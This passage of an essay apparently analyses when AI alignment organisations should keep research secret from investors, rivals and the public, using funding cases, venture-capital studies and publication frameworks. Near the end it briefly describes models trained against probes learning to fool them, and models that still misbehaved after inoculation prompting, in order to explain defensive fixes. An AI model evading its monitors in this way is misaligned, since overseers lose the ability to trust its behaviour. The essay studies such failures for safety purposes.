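The founders gain about $7 million by explaining the method, even though this makes the company worth $40 million less. The investors lose about $47 million, which is the fall in the company's value plus the founders' gain. Without the explanation, they would have paid $20 million for shares worth $67 million, but now the shares they buy for $20 million are worth only $20 million.

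In general, suppose a company needs an amount *I*, and is worth *V* if the secret lasts and *D* if the founders explain it. If investors who are told nothing value it at *P*, explaining the method makes the founders richer when

*V* − *D* < *I* × (*V*/*P* − 1)

The left side is the value the company loses when rivals learn about the method. The right side is how much the founders would otherwise undersell their shares, which is $47 million in the example.

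Founders can often do better by revealing only part of what they know. Suppose they show investors how well their model performs but don't explain how they trained it. Rivals learn that the method works, which reduces the company's value to $190 million. Investors are impressed but still unsure, so they value it at $120 million.

| What investors learn | Real value of the company | Investors' valuation | Share sold | Founders' share is worth |
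|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200m | $60m | 33.3% | $133m |
| The results | $190m | $120m | 16.7% | $158m |
| The method | $160m | $160m | 12.5% | $140m |

This ranking depends on invented numbers. If many rivals could work out the method just from hearing that it worked, showing the results might do nearly as much damage as explaining everything. The example also assumes that investors who know nothing will offer a low price, but many would refuse to invest. They have some reason to refuse, because the founders most willing to accept a low price often have the weakest methods.

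Founders who also consider the harm from the method spreading may choose differently. In the example, they earn $7 million more by explaining the method than by staying silent. If they would give up more than that to keep a capability gain from rival developers, they should say nothing and accept the worse deal. But the $40 million the company loses isn't necessarily a loss to everyone else. Arrow argued that, once information exists, society benefits most when anyone can use it for free. If the method mainly makes AI systems more honest, its spread to rivals could be the deal's best result.

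Investors who care only about returns will not weigh these effects. Once they have invested, they also have a reason to discourage disclosure, because they own part of the secret. This may suit founders who fear that the method will spread, but not those who planned to publish the safety benefits later.

### Funders who want access for its own sake

The model assumes investors want information only to decide what to pay. But some funders want the information more than the financial return, so founders can't satisfy them by accepting a lower price.

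Elon Musk invested in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. He told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a profit (Shen, 2017). *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) puts the investment at $5 million and dates the idea to a 2012 conversation in which Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, told Musk that AI might endanger humanity.

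Investing in DeepMind to observe it gave Musk little control over the company. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise money to stop the sale and failed. Google set up a safety council with Musk as a member, and it met once. Isaacson also reports that Musk had described DeepMind to Google's Larry Page a few weeks after his first conversation with Hassabis. Nothing suggests that this revealed technical secrets or led to the purchase, but it shows that an investor who comes to observe may also tell others what they have seen.

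Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later supported MIRI, sought a closer relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation responded with a larger proposal. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, for which it received no shares. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member were to oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI would do with the money.

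It wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and also hoped to understand AI research better and judge which other projects to support. A funder that wants this understanding needs to know about research directions, disagreements and failures. It will also use what it learns when dealing with other organisations, even if it never repeats a confidential detail.

According to the same document, Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with one of the few companies at the front of AI research, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It thought Vicarious might also qualify, but Vicarious published so much less about its research that the foundation couldn't be confident it did. Greater openness might not have won Vicarious a grant, but MIRI had similar reasons for expecting to lose donors through secrecy.

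Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, in *How Do Social Defenses Work?*, found from interviews and earlier research that large companies investing in start-ups were particularly eager to learn about technologies that might disrupt their own business. They learned from due diligence before an investment and from regular contact afterwards, so they could learn something even from start-ups they decided not to fund. Few took board seats, so most had no legal duty to act in the start-up's interest.

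### Conjecture and Goodfire

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the secretive alignment organisation Conjecture, wrote that charitable funders had set far more hurdles and imposed more conditions than the "laissez-faire" venture capitalists Conjecture had met. He was answering questions in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a public question-and-answer session. Conjecture wanted an eight-figure sum as soon as possible. Charities were good at making small and medium-sized grants, but Leahy said they were generally not interested in giving that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas.

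Conjecture had already decided to keep research private by default, so some investors were evidently willing to fund a secretive alignment company. But Leahy didn't specify what conditions the charities attached to their money, or how much Conjecture had told its investors, who may have seen a great deal in private. Early 2022 was also a good time to raise venture capital, and investors might have been more demanding in a worse year.

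Leahy planned to earn money from software products, built by teams that worked largely separately from the alignment researchers. He presented this mainly as a way to pay for research without distracting the people doing it. It could also help with confidentiality, because investors can judge a product by its sales without learning about the research. But if investors care mainly about the product, the company may find it harder to justify spending their money on research they can't see. When somebody asked about profits, Leahy said the investors were more interested in progress.

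Goodfire raised far more while describing its research publicly in broad terms. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company announced a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It mentioned its work on reducing false statements and named several organisations that used its technology, but gave few technical details. In a separate essay, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and co-founder, set out the aims of the company's research on training models. He said that workable algorithms existed but didn't describe them, and promised demonstrations and papers over the following weeks. This resembles the middle row of the table, although the public doesn't know what Goodfire showed its investors.

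Investors expect a company to sell something eventually, and the most obvious customers for a training method are the leading AI companies. In an online discussion of whether Goodfire's research could be dangerous, McGrath called them "terrible customers" from a commercial point of view. There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. The customer would then have a strong incentive to do the work itself, because the technology is close to what it already does. McGrath also expected the best techniques to require major changes to the customer's training software, which Goodfire could hardly make without revealing how the techniques worked.

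This is the disclosure paradox again, but the customer is much better able than an investor to use what it learns. McGrath suggested Goodfire might sell the leading companies other things, such as tools for monitoring finished models. But he recognised that a good alignment technique is worthless unless somebody uses it "when it counts", and admitted he hadn't worked out how that would happen.

A critic replied that a leading AI company was more likely to buy Goodfire outright, perhaps after using its products for a while. An acquisition would remove most of the obstacle, because the buyer would no longer have an incentive to cut Goodfire out, and Goodfire's researchers could adapt the training software themselves. The critic also doubted that the changes would need to be so large, and asked how Goodfire's investors expected to make money if not from the companies that train the most powerful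 models. McGrath's objection is therefore a reason to think a simple sale is less likely, but it gives little reason to think the technology won't reach a leading developer.

An acquisition still requires some disclosure before the deal, while the buyer can still withdraw. Anton and Yao note that companies normally sign confidentiality agreements at this stage, often with limits on hiring each other's staff. They cite Kroll Associates, an investigations firm that sued the accountants Coopers & Lybrand for luring away key managers after merger talks failed. An AI company may get most of what it wanted from an acquisition by hiring three of the start-up's best researchers instead.

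### Raising billions while revealing little

Some founders seem to escape the paradox. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build safe AI that is far more capable than people. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), reports that SSI raised $1 billion that September, when it had ten employees, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. If those valuations include the new money, SSI sold about a fifth of the company in the first round and a sixteenth in the second.

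SSI still had no product and no revenue when the chipmaker Nvidia made a further investment in July 2026, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the sum, but eWeek's headline, *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever's SSI*, gave a figure. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total that SSI had raised at $7 billion. The reported amounts are not fully consistent, but all are very large for a company whose product was still unknown.

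Similarly, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, according to the website Circlo. The company released its first AI model about a year later.

These cases count against a strong version of Arrow's paradox, in which nobody pays for what they haven't seen. But they are better evidence that founders can keep secrets from the public than from investors. Nvidia had already joined SSI's 2025 round when it announced a later investment, which it said it made "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Outsiders don't know how much it saw, and it may have made its first investment with less information.

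Nvidia has a conflict of interest too, since it supplies chips to SSI's competitors and builds its own language models. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also invested in SSI in 2025. When Nvidia announced its investment in Thinking Machines, it said the two companies had agreed to work on systems for training and running AI models on Nvidia's hardware. That work would probably involve telling Nvidia at least something about how Thinking Machines trains its models. A famous founder may be able to keep the company's work secret from the public for years but still have to show some of it to one or two powerful companies.

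Even announcing a large investment reveals something about an organisation's research. SSI said that its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year. Rivals learned that Sutskever's team had found something promising enough to justify a much larger experiment. This was a weaker hint than OpenAI's demonstration of its first reasoning model, because SSI didn't say what it had found and would have sounded optimistic anyway.

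Sutskever could raise money on these terms because investors had other evidence about him. He had contributed to several of the most important advances in AI, beginning with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Arrow's buyer, who pays according to what similar information has been worth, would pay a great deal for research by someone with that record. Investors also had evidence about Murati, who had led much of the technical work at OpenAI. Few alignment researchers could offer investors anything comparable.

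But founders may not need to explain their method. In the invented example, investors who knew nothing valued the company at $60 million. If the founders' reputation raised this to $67 million, staying silent would leave them as well off as explaining the method. At $100 million, staying silent would leave them $20 million better off. A respected previous paper, a product with paying customers or a recommendation from a trusted researcher could plausibly make that much difference. Conjecture's founders were not famous outside AI, but researchers knew them for EleutherAI, a group that had publicly released large language models.

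Raising money in secret is harder for an unknown team whose only evidence is the secret itself. Such teams rarely make the news when investors turn them down, so the published examples make secretive fundraising look easier than it is. An unknown team probably has to reveal more, raise less or find a funder who already knows its members. Knowing a funder helped OpenAI too. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. People with such ties can judge a team without reading its unpublished research, but the ties make their judgement harder for outsiders to trust.

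### Defences before a deal

Founders can control when they reveal information as well as how much. Wilson Sonsini and Cooley both advise them to leave sensitive details out of early meetings and explain more as the relationship develops. An alignment company might first describe the problem it is solving, then let investors test its model with their own questions, since the company could prepare for questions it chose itself. It might explain its method only when the investors have agreed on a price and seem likely to complete the deal. By then, they have spent time and money on it and have more to lose by walking away.

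A company could also put off fundraising until it has better results or has filed for a patent. This is risky when others are close to the same discovery. In the earlier invented example with four rivals and some leaks, a secret has only a 52 per cent chance of lasting another six months. Raising a smaller sum first may be better than waiting. If the company in the fundraising example needed only $10 million and the valuations stayed the same, the founders would end up with $167 million if they stayed silent and $150 million if they explained the method. They could use the first $10 million to produce results that convince investors without an explanation of the method, then sell more shares at a higher price.

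A patent lets an inventor explain an idea and still control who may use it. Unlike a trade secret, it can be enforced against somebody who found the same thing independently. In return, the inventor must publish a description detailed enough for others to follow. Anton and Yao (2004) argue that companies rely more on secrecy as their inventions become more important, because legal protection is often limited and disclosure makes imitation easier.

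Patents on AI methods are particularly hard to enforce, because a rival can use a training method inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner will probably never see it. Courts may also reject a patent on the grounds that it covers only an abstract mathematical idea. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and rivals may well have found the method by then, so a patent may reveal less than it seems to. It is still a poor choice for a method that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, since it protects the owner's income but tells everybody how the method works.

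Intermediaries such as venture capitalists can make it safer to deal with an investor that has reasons to copy. Hallen and colleagues looked at which of 700 young American technology companies accepted money from large corporations between 1979 and 2003. Companies were more likely to accept it if they already had well-connected venture capitalists as investors, especially when they couldn't protect themselves through the law or by waiting to take the money. Well-connected venture capitalists can warn others about a corporation that steals ideas and refuse to work with it again. They can also steer a young company towards a corporation whose interests fit its own.

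The study covers which relationships formed, not whether the young companies' secrets stayed safe afterwards, so founders may have felt protected when they weren't. To use this defence, an unknown company must also first win over a respected venture capitalist. Alternatively, an independent expert could examine the method and tell investors only whether it works. Only one more person would then learn the method, instead of a whole investment team, but both sides must trust the expert's judgement and discretion, and in a small field the best-qualified experts may work for rivals.

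Choosing a single funder reduces the number of people who learn the secret. If a company explains its method to 20 investors, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that none of them does is 54 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if it tells one. The company can also check beforehand whether that funder has money in any of its competitors, while checking 20 would take far longer.

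*Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development* describes a similar choice for a research group that sells knowledge to two competing product developers. The group can patent the knowledge and offer it openly, in which case some of it leaks to both developers, or sell it privately to one of them. In this model, groups with more valuable knowledge tend to prefer the private sale. The buyer needs assurance that the group won't also sell the knowledge to the other developer, so the group takes a share of the buyer's future revenue, which a second sale would reduce. This arrangement would also give an alignment organisation a financial interest in one developer's success, which may make it reluctant to share a safety improvement with that developer's rivals, even if sharing would do more good.

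A single funder also has much power over the organisation it supports. Founders without a competing offer may have to accept a low price or give up more control. Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too much of a group's budget, partly because the group might become dependent on it and accountable to nobody else. A single funder can also disappear. When Conjecture answered questions in April 2022, one researcher suggested the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a plentiful source of money for alignment work. FTX collapsed seven months later, and organisations that had been counting on its grants had to find new funders and explain their work to them at short notice.

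## What happens to confidential research once investors have access?

Before a deal, founders can limit what an investor learns by explaining their method late or not at all. After the deal, the investor usually has a legal right to learn more, and keeps that right for years. It may also invest in a competitor during that time.

### Ways of learning after a deal

An investor with a large stake often appoints a director. Directors vote on the company's plans, so they hear about research budgets, promising results and failed projects. A board observer attends the same meetings without a vote, and usually doesn't owe the company a director's legal duties. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, took an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the company's leadership crisis in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left OpenAI's board in March 2023,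 citing possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies.

Investors without a board seat usually rely on information rights. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), a model contract from the US venture capital industry's trade association, lists information rights among the most common subjects of such agreements. These rights typically let larger investors receive accounts and budgets, visit the company and question its managers. The company can normally refuse to share trade secrets, but if a budget suddenly includes a great deal of rented computing power, an informed reader can infer that an experiment has gone well.

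Some contracts treat access to technical knowledge as a separate right, so a company can sell shares without granting it. NVCA's *Model ROFRA* (2026), which covers sales of existing shares, defines a group of rights that matter under US rules on foreign investment, including control of the company, access to important nonpublic technical information, and a board seat or observer position.

Large technology companies that invest in AI have further ways to learn about a company's confidential research. In a technical partnership, engineers from both companies work together. Anthropic, for example, has helped Amazon improve its Trainium chips for training AI models, and chip designers can make better improvements if they know what calculations the models perform. An investor may also receive a licence to use the company's technology, and somebody usually has to explain a method before the investor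 can use it. The company may also run its research on the investor's computers. Contracts and encryption can stop the investor from reading the code, but the investor still knows how many chips the company is using and for how long.

### Device makers that shared an investor

Research on venture capital suggests that founders have reason to worry about an investor who also backs a competitor. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied all 147 venture-backed US start-ups that were founded between 1986 and 2007 and made devices for minimally invasive surgery. They counted two companies as competitors if both worked mainly in the same branch of medicine, such as cardiology or urology.

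For each company and year, the researchers counted the competitors that shared an investor with it. They called each of these links an indirect tie and assumed that an investment created a tie for three years. In a given year, 53 per cent of the companies had at least one indirect tie, although only 133 of the 751 venture capital firms had backed competitors.

The researchers measured innovation by the number of new devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for sale. The average company had about one approval every two years. Having one indirect tie rather than none was associated with 30 per cent fewer approvals a year, after adjusting for age, funding, patents and several other factors.

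By the same formula, going from one tie to ten reduces approvals by only about another 16 per cent. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of ties, which makes the first tie count most. When the researchers used the plain number instead, they found no significant relationship. Their results are therefore better evidence that sharing an investor with a competitor matters than of how much it matters.

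Pahnke and colleagues think investors pass information to whichever competitor they expect to win. A venture capital fund makes most of its money from a few big successes, so it may gain by helping one company at another's expense. If so, the harm should depend on how the investor regards each company, and the results mostly fit this:

| The company's position | Change in yearly approvals with one tie |
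|---|---|
| It was the first of the competitors to receive the investor's money | 34% fewer |
| The investor has funded it in fewer rounds than its competitor | 55% fewer |
| The investor has funded it in more rounds than its competitor | Almost none |
| It is farther from the investor than its competitor is | 56% fewer |
| It is closer to the investor than its competitor is | 21% more |
| It has a high-status investor | 43% fewer |
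| It has no high-status investor | 22% fewer |

"High-status" here means one of the 30 venture capital firms best connected to other investors. The results for status and for being funded first are weaker than the others because they lost statistical significance when the researchers tested all the conditions together.

One result contradicted the study's prediction that reputable investors would be more careful. An indirect tie was associated with almost 80 per cent fewer approvals when the shared investors scored 75 out of 100 for reputation, and 35 per cent fewer when they scored 25. Lawyers often tell founders to rely on an investor's reputation instead of a non-disclosure agreement, and this result is evidence against that advice. However, the score was based on investors' financial record and ability to raise money, which may have little to do with keeping secrets.

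An industry expert told the researchers that product designs and regulatory information were leaking, but nobody in the study observed a leak. Every venture capitalist they interviewed said that some firms backed competitors but that their own didn't. The researchers also looked at patents, which list the earlier patents they build on. Competitors cited each other's patents about four times as often after they began sharing an investor. But companies that shared an investor without competing also cited each other almost three times as often, so much of the increase among competitors may have come from harmless contact.

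### Why the first company may lose

*Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require a leak. An investor who has funded one company in a field gets better at judging others and attracts stronger founders. The second company it funds there is therefore often better than the first, and the investor may then give it more help.

Leccese's model shows why. Two start-ups with the same investor have chances of success *q*₁ and *q*₂. A company that succeeds alone is worth *R* to the investor. If both succeed, competition reduces the value of each to *R*(1 − *φ*), where a higher *φ* means fiercer competition. The investor can expect the two together to be worth

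*R*(*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2*φq*₁*q*₂)

In an invented example, *R* is $100 million and the two companies' chances of success are 30 and 60 per cent. If competition is so fierce that two successes leave no profit (*φ* = 1), the investor can expect $54 million. Raising the weaker company's chance by ten percentage points reduces this to $52 million, while doing the same for the stronger company increases it to $58 million. The investor is therefore better off not helping the weaker company, even if helping costs nothing. With milder competition (*φ* = 0.5), helping either company increases the investor's expected return.

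Leccese tested the idea with funding records from 2008 to 2021, covering 33,796 start-ups that raised their first round of venture capital between 2008 and 2019. An algorithm sorted the companies into about 200 fields by comparing their business descriptions. About 29 per cent shared their main investor with an active competitor at some point.

Simply comparing these companies with the rest would be misleading, because investors choose whom to fund. Leccese therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a company shares an investor with a competitor but should not otherwise affect its success. The instrument was whether the investor had already backed competitors in a different field. Investors who had were about 40 percentage points more likely to back competitors again.

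On average, a company had a 25 per cent chance of raising money in any given year. That chance rose by about four percentage points for a company that took money from an investor that had already funded a competitor. For the company funded first, the chance fell by about 11 points. But that company had been about ten points ahead of start-ups that never shared an investor with a competitor, so most of the fall was the loss of that lead. When an investor first funded both companies in the same year, both did better than start-ups that never shared an investor with a competitor.

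The instrument may not fully isolate the effect of sharing an investor, because investors who often back competitors tend to be large and experienced, and may help their companies in ways unrelated to owning two rivals. Leccese calls the results strong evidence of different outcomes, but not definitive estimates of cause and effect. The data also can't show whether the investor passed on information, spent less time on the first company or refused it more money. Investors probably did intervene in some way, since companies that shared an investor with a competitor became more likely to replace an executive or lose a director.

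Leccese also discusses studies with different results. Eldar and Grennan found that start-ups sharing an investor with others in the same broad industry raised more money and failed less often. Their study used changes in state law that let companies agree in advance not to hold investors liable for pursuing conflicting business opportunities. González-Uribe found that when a company joined an investor's portfolio, its exchanges with the other companies in that portfolio rose by about 60 per cent. In the pharmaceutical industry, Li, Liu and Taylor found that investors tended to withhold money from drug projects that fell behind a similar project they also owned.

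The disagreement may be partly about how closely the companies compete. Firms in the same broad industry can often help each other, while two firms developing the same drug are in a race. A company with a new method for making AI models more honest is probably more like the drug developers if its competitors are working on the same method. But if its main aim is to make AI safer, it may be glad when an investor passes the method on.

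### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research

Microsoft has had a contractual right to OpenAI's methods, so it doesn't need a leak to learn them. OpenAI (2025) described the terms in October, when Microsoft's stake was about 27 per cent and worth roughly $135 billion. The terms treat research separately from models and products.

OpenAI defines research as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, plus models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to this research were to last through 2030 or until an independent expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Microsoft's rights to models and products last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".

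A model's architecture, its weights and the code used for fine-tuning don't count as research under the agreement, so the earlier end date doesn't apply to them. Developers often use fine-tuning to train a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests, so Microsoft could lose its right to a confidential alignment method and still have the code that implements it.

Even the shorter period is long compared with the few months for which AI companies seem to keep a visible lead. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power, but OpenAI said the limit was far above what developers used to train leading models at the time. The agreement therefore only loosely restricts Microsoft from using OpenAI's secrets to compete with it.

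The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft didn't mention research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the rights from October 2025 still apply. OpenAI may now license its models to other partners, so more companies could learn how they work.

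### Cloud companies that fund AI developers

Microsoft's position is unusual only in how much of it is public. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's legal powers to obtain non-public documents.

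The staff found that the cloud companies received substantial shares in the developers, along with some rights to be consulted and to restrict what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the cloud company's own services. The staff warned that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not have, but didn't conclude that anyone had misused this information.

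More of Anthropic's terms became public in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes except where the law requires them. If a partner sells these shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

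Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts filed with Anthropic's IPO application. They limit Amazon's stake to 12 per cent and let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including prices, the revenue targets and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's money. US rules allow this for confidential information that isn't important to investors. A company selling shares to the public can therefore keep some of its arrangements with earlier investors private.

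Google has had less formal access to Anthropic than its investment might suggest. According to Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table*, court disclosures reported in early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of the company but had no voting control, board seat or board observer. Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. It supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud computing, and not having a board seat doesn't affect what it learns as a supplier.

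Amazon is also backing two rivals. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before it said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI in turn planned to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was funded first, which was the worse position in both venture capital studies. But Anthropic is far larger than the companies in those studies, and Amazon would lose an important customer if Anthropic stopped trusting it.

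### What the remedies can and can't stop

A remedy helps most when few others are looking for the same result. In the earlier invented example with four rivals and some leaks, a secret has a 27 per cent chance of lasting a year. If an investor with access adds 0.2 to the yearly leak rate, that chance falls to 22 per cent, and the mean lead time falls from nine months to eight. With no rivals, the same increase lowers the chance from 74 to 61 per cent and the mean lead time from 40 months to 24.

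The simplest remedy is to sell a purely financial stake, without a board seat, an observer or any right to technical information. This stops routine reports and meetings, and works well for an investor that has no other dealings with the company. It does much less to restrain an investor that also supplies the company's chips and computers. It may also put off large technology companies, which typically invest more for early access to new technology and talent than for financial returns, according to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*.

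An exclusivity clause forbids an investor to back competitors, which would prevent the indirect ties that Pahnke and colleagues studied, but young companies rarely have the bargaining power to insist on one. NVCA notes that most large venture capital funds expect contracts to state that the funds don't count as competitors, and it advises caution with strategic investors that may compete. An exclusivity clause also doesn't help if the investor develops a rival product itself. It is hard to write a clause that stays accurate for several years, since a company that only inspects AI models today may be training them by next year.

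Even OpenAI seems to have accepted less than full exclusivity from its investors. In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. In a later court case, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that there was a general ban. He said OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors.

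This is easier for investors to accept, because they can still put money into several AI companies. It also stops them from receiving new secrets after they take an active role at a rival. But they still know what they have already learned, which may be enough to help the rival for several months. Mohr Davidow, a venture capital firm, sold its stake in the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2009 to invest in a direct competitor, Navigenics. Selling the stake could end the firm's access to 23andMe's plans, but its partners would still remember the plans they had already seen.

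An investor that wants to keep its stakes in both companies can set up an information barrier, so that the people who deal with one company don't deal with the other or see its documents. This prevents careless sharing and is fairly cheap for a large organisation. But at a small venture capital firm, the same few partners may discuss every investment, and even at a large company, somebody at the top usually oversees both sides.

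Barriers also depend on staff following the rules. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI employees were upset because Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the two companies had agreed on. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so this was less serious than theft, and OpenAI could tell that it had happened. It would be much harder to notice an investor passing on a secret as advice to another company.

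Courts offer limited help in such cases. The investment firm ABS Capital Partners invested in Alarm.com, which makes home security software, and had representatives on its board. When ABS later bought into a competitor, Alarm.com sued it for misusing confidential information. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2018, partly because Alarm.com had signed an agreement allowing ABS to invest in competitors. The court also held that ABS's access to the secrets and later investment in a rival were not enough to suggest misuse. Founders can avoid agreeing to such a term by reading the contract carefully, but they will seldom have better evidence of misuse than Alarm.com did.

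Investors might also try to tell the company what to do with its secrets, a separate problem that governance addresses. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. A single special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements make it hard for Amazon or Google to order Anthropic to publish a method or share it with them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the structure protects research from investors more reliably than from the company's own leaders.

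A board's formal control may have little effect when the company depends on an investor's money or computers. Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public interest may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work alone. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research had made the threat more credible.

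Companies can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them could easily stop its research by cutting it off. But all three learn something about how much computing power Anthropic needs and when, and all three also develop their own AI models.

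## When does publishing do more good than withholding?

Withholding a method does some harm as well as preventing it. Other developers go on using worse safety techniques, outsiders can't check the method for mistakes, and researchers elsewhere may spend months on a problem that somebody has already solved. An organisation that keeps a method private has to believe that letting it spread would do more harm than this, by speeding up AI capabilities or helping people misuse them.

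The answer depends on what the organisation would publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He was more worried about sharing source code and scientific insights, and he saw arguments for and against announcing what AI systems can do.

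Bostrom's main worry was the last stage of a race to build extremely powerful AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test controls for it. It can wait if it is two years ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, stopping will put it behind a rival, perhaps a less careful one. A developer with close rivals may also be unwilling to use a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker. Bostrom added that publishing research long before this stage does little harm, because the research would have spread by then anyway. As AI improves and the last stage gets closer, this exception covers less research.

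On the other hand, Bostrom expected safety work to gain more from outside criticism than other AI research does. Developers usually notice when a system doesn't work, but they can go on believing that an unsafe system is safe. With inoculation prompting, for example, later researchers found conditions under which the supposedly fixed models still misbehaved. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety than on a company's products, because everyone benefits from safety. Bostrom noted that this argument could be reversed for an unusually conscientious group, whose own staff might care more about safety than outside helpers do.

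Publishing alignment-relevant technology often reveals too much else to meet Bostrom's condition. An explanation of the twelve-person company's method, for example, would help rivals with both honesty and programming. Sometimes a company can separate the two, for instance by publishing how a method fails but not the method itself. Otherwise it has to weigh the harm of publishing against the benefit.

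### Attackers, defenders and fixes

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to make this comparison when the concern is misuse. They asked whether publishing a piece of research would give more help to attackers, their term for people who want to cause harm, or to people trying to prevent it.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the result anyway or couldn't use it. It therefore most helps those with enough skill to apply an idea but not enough to discover it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. An unexpected scientific insight helps skilled engineers, code helps people who couldn't have written it from a description, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

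The same considerations apply to defenders, but they also need a fix that works and that people will adopt. AI differs in this respect from software security, from which AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was more like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would often make people less secure.

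The main analysis covers deliberate harm, but an appendix extends it to careless use, which is probably the greater concern for an alignment method. Goodfire's method for reducing false statements, which uses probes to reward a model for correcting itself, illustrates how publishing might compare with withholding.

The paper gives little help to anyone who wants to misuse it. They could reverse the reward to train a model that lies, or use probes to steer a model away from forbidden political subjects, but training the model on suitable examples is a simpler way to do either. A more likely harm is that a careless developer tries the obvious version of the method and ends up with a model that has learned to fool the probes. Withholding the paper wouldn't reliably prevent this, because many researchers already knew the general idea of training against a probe. Publishing it gives other developers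 the fix, which is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the model. They can adopt this easily, even if nobody else changes their behaviour.

Publishing therefore looks like the right decision as far as misuse is concerned. A developer might still trust the method too much on models far larger than the one Goodfire tested, but outside researchers can look for failures on those models only if they know how the method works.

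The twelve-person company's method might do equally well in this comparison, but publishing it could still be a mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the wider consequences of spreading a technology, so their framework doesn't include the harm from making every developer's models better at programming.

### A rule for deciding

A simple formula can include both kinds of harm. Suppose a result would stay exclusive for a mean of *T* years. Each year of secrecy avoids harm worth *c* and gives up benefits worth *b*, and secrecy has a fixed cost *K*, such as setting up restricted computers and losing a grant from a funder who wanted open research. Compared with publishing immediately, withholding is worth

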